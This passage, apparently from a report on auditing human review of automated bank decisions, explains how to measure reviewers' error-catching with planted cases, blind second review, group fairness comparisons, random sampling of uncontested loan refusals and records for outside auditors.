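If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, they correct 35 errors in 1,000 cases. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly override less than about 3.7% of the software's 950 right decisions. If they override 10% of them, they create 95 new errors. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases and reviewers still catch 70% of its errors, the limit drops to about 0.7%. Reviewers who reduced errors with the old model can therefore increase them with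 the new one without changing how they work, so the bank should test reviewers again whenever it replaces the model.

Too many planted cases would distort the test, because people look harder when errors are common. Fifty planted cases would make little difference to a team that handles 10,000 alerts a month, but they would be a sixth of the month's work for a team that handles 300 credit reviews. For the smaller team, it is better to plant about four a month and wait a year for the result.

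Credit files with a corrected entry make good test cases. For alerts, the bank can take an old case and remove an important payment from the software's summary while leaving it in the account. An analyst passes if she finds the payment, as Marek's analyst had to find the eleven small ones. The bank can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already discovered. Some kinds have escaped everyone, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

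### Deciding the same case twice

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a case without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. When the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague looks at the file. The method works for live cases, including applications an underwriter refused against the software's advice.

High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that review works. Two underwriters who each confirm 97% of refusals without reading them will agree in about 94% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two underwriters agree in 96% of cases, kappa is only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

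The bank can also measure how much the software influences its reviewers. It takes 200 applications that the software refused and hides the software's result from reviewers in a random half of them. Suppose reviewers refuse 97 out of 100 applications when they see the result and 85 out of 100 when they don't. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100, so seeing the result probably changes some decisions. To find out whether it improves them, a senior underwriter who doesn't know which half a case came from can check all 200 decisions and count the mistakes in each half.

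The time a reviewer spends on a case is easy to record but hard to interpret without also looking at how many planted errors the reviewer catches. Suppose reviewers spent less than five minutes on 15 of the 50 planted errors and caught four, but spent longer on the other 35 and caught 31. Haste is then a likely cause of the misses. But careful reviewers may also work more slowly, so the bank should check whether the same reviewer catches more when she takes longer. It is also worth comparing catch rates in the morning and late afternoon, since Chen and colleagues found that tired loan officers added less value.

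### Comparing groups of customers

Reviewers can correct errors and still make a bank's lending decisions less fair. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply for loans, and underwriters review every refusal.

| | Women refused | Men refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the software | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| After human review | 29% | 22% | 7 points |

Both groups benefit, but the underwriters have overturned 150 refusals of men and only 50 of women, and the gap has grown. The bank would not find this by testing the model or by checking the overall override rate. It has to record the result for each group before and after review, which is consistent with Gaudeul and colleagues' recommendation to monitor joint outcomes.

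The wider gap may have causes other than prejudice. For example, more men may have sent new evidence. To check, the bank can compare cases with similar evidence, or plant files that are identical except for the name. With planted files, it would need about 350 for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers catch 70% of errors for one group and 60% for the other. For most banks, the records of real decisions will therefore be more informative.

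### Refusals that nobody contests

Many banks judge their credit decisions by the complaints they receive. In an invented example, a bank refuses 3,000 applicants, and 150 of them contest the refusal. Reviewers find that 60 of those refusals were wrong. The bank then takes a random sample of 300 from the 2,850 refusals that nobody contested and finds that 24 of them (8%) were wrong. This implies about 228 wrong refusals among the 2,850, with a 95% interval of roughly 150 to 330.

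| Refusals | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Not contested | 2,850 | About 228 | 8% |
| All | 3,000 | About 288 | 9.6% |

Refusals that applicants contest are a poor guide to the rest. If the bank had looked only at contested cases, it might have concluded that it made 60 mistakes and that 40% of its refusals were wrong. It actually made nearly five times that many mistakes, and about a tenth of its refusals were wrong.

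The sample has to be random. If a manager picks 300 files that look interesting, the bank can't generalize from them to the rest. Reviewers should also contact the applicants in the sample, as they would in a review on request. At 40 minutes each, 300 reviews take 200 hours. A bank that finds this too expensive can spread the sample over a year, as it can with automatically closed alerts.

The bank should correct the 24 wrong refusals it has found and trace their causes, as it did after Ana's review. Tracing the causes may help it find many of the remaining 200 or so wrong refusals.

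### Records for an outside check

An auditor or supervisor should be able to repeat these calculations without relying on the bank's own summary. This requires the records listed in the table, most of which software can create automatically.

| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| A list of every decision, including those that no person reviewed | Whether a sample is complete and random |
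| The data, score, model version and rules at the time of the decision | Whether the software would produce the same result again |
| The software's result and the final decision, in separate fields | Override rates, and differences between groups before and after review |
| The reviewer's own view, with the time she entered it and the time she first saw the result | Whether she formed it independently |
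| A code for the reviewer, the time spent and the documents opened | Hurried reviews and differences between reviewers |
| The reason for the decision, with at least one fact from the file | Whether an override or a confirmation was justified |
| Requests for review, the evidence customers sent and the outcomes | How contested cases differ from the rest |
| Planted cases, with the right answers and the date someone fixed them | The share of errors caught and of right decisions wrongly overridden |
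| Later repayments by borrowers whom an underwriter approved against the score | Whether such approvals were sound |
| Faults found, with the date and the repair | Whether the bank acted on its own tests |

Someone outside the review team should hold the answers to the planted cases. The software should date every entry when it is made, so that the bank avoids undated lists like bunq's.

The outside auditor should draw the sample, since a bank that chooses the files can choose its best ones. She should also decide some of the cases herself before she reads what the reviewer wrote. If she starts with a well-written reason for a refusal, she may accept it as readily as an underwriter accepts an automated score.
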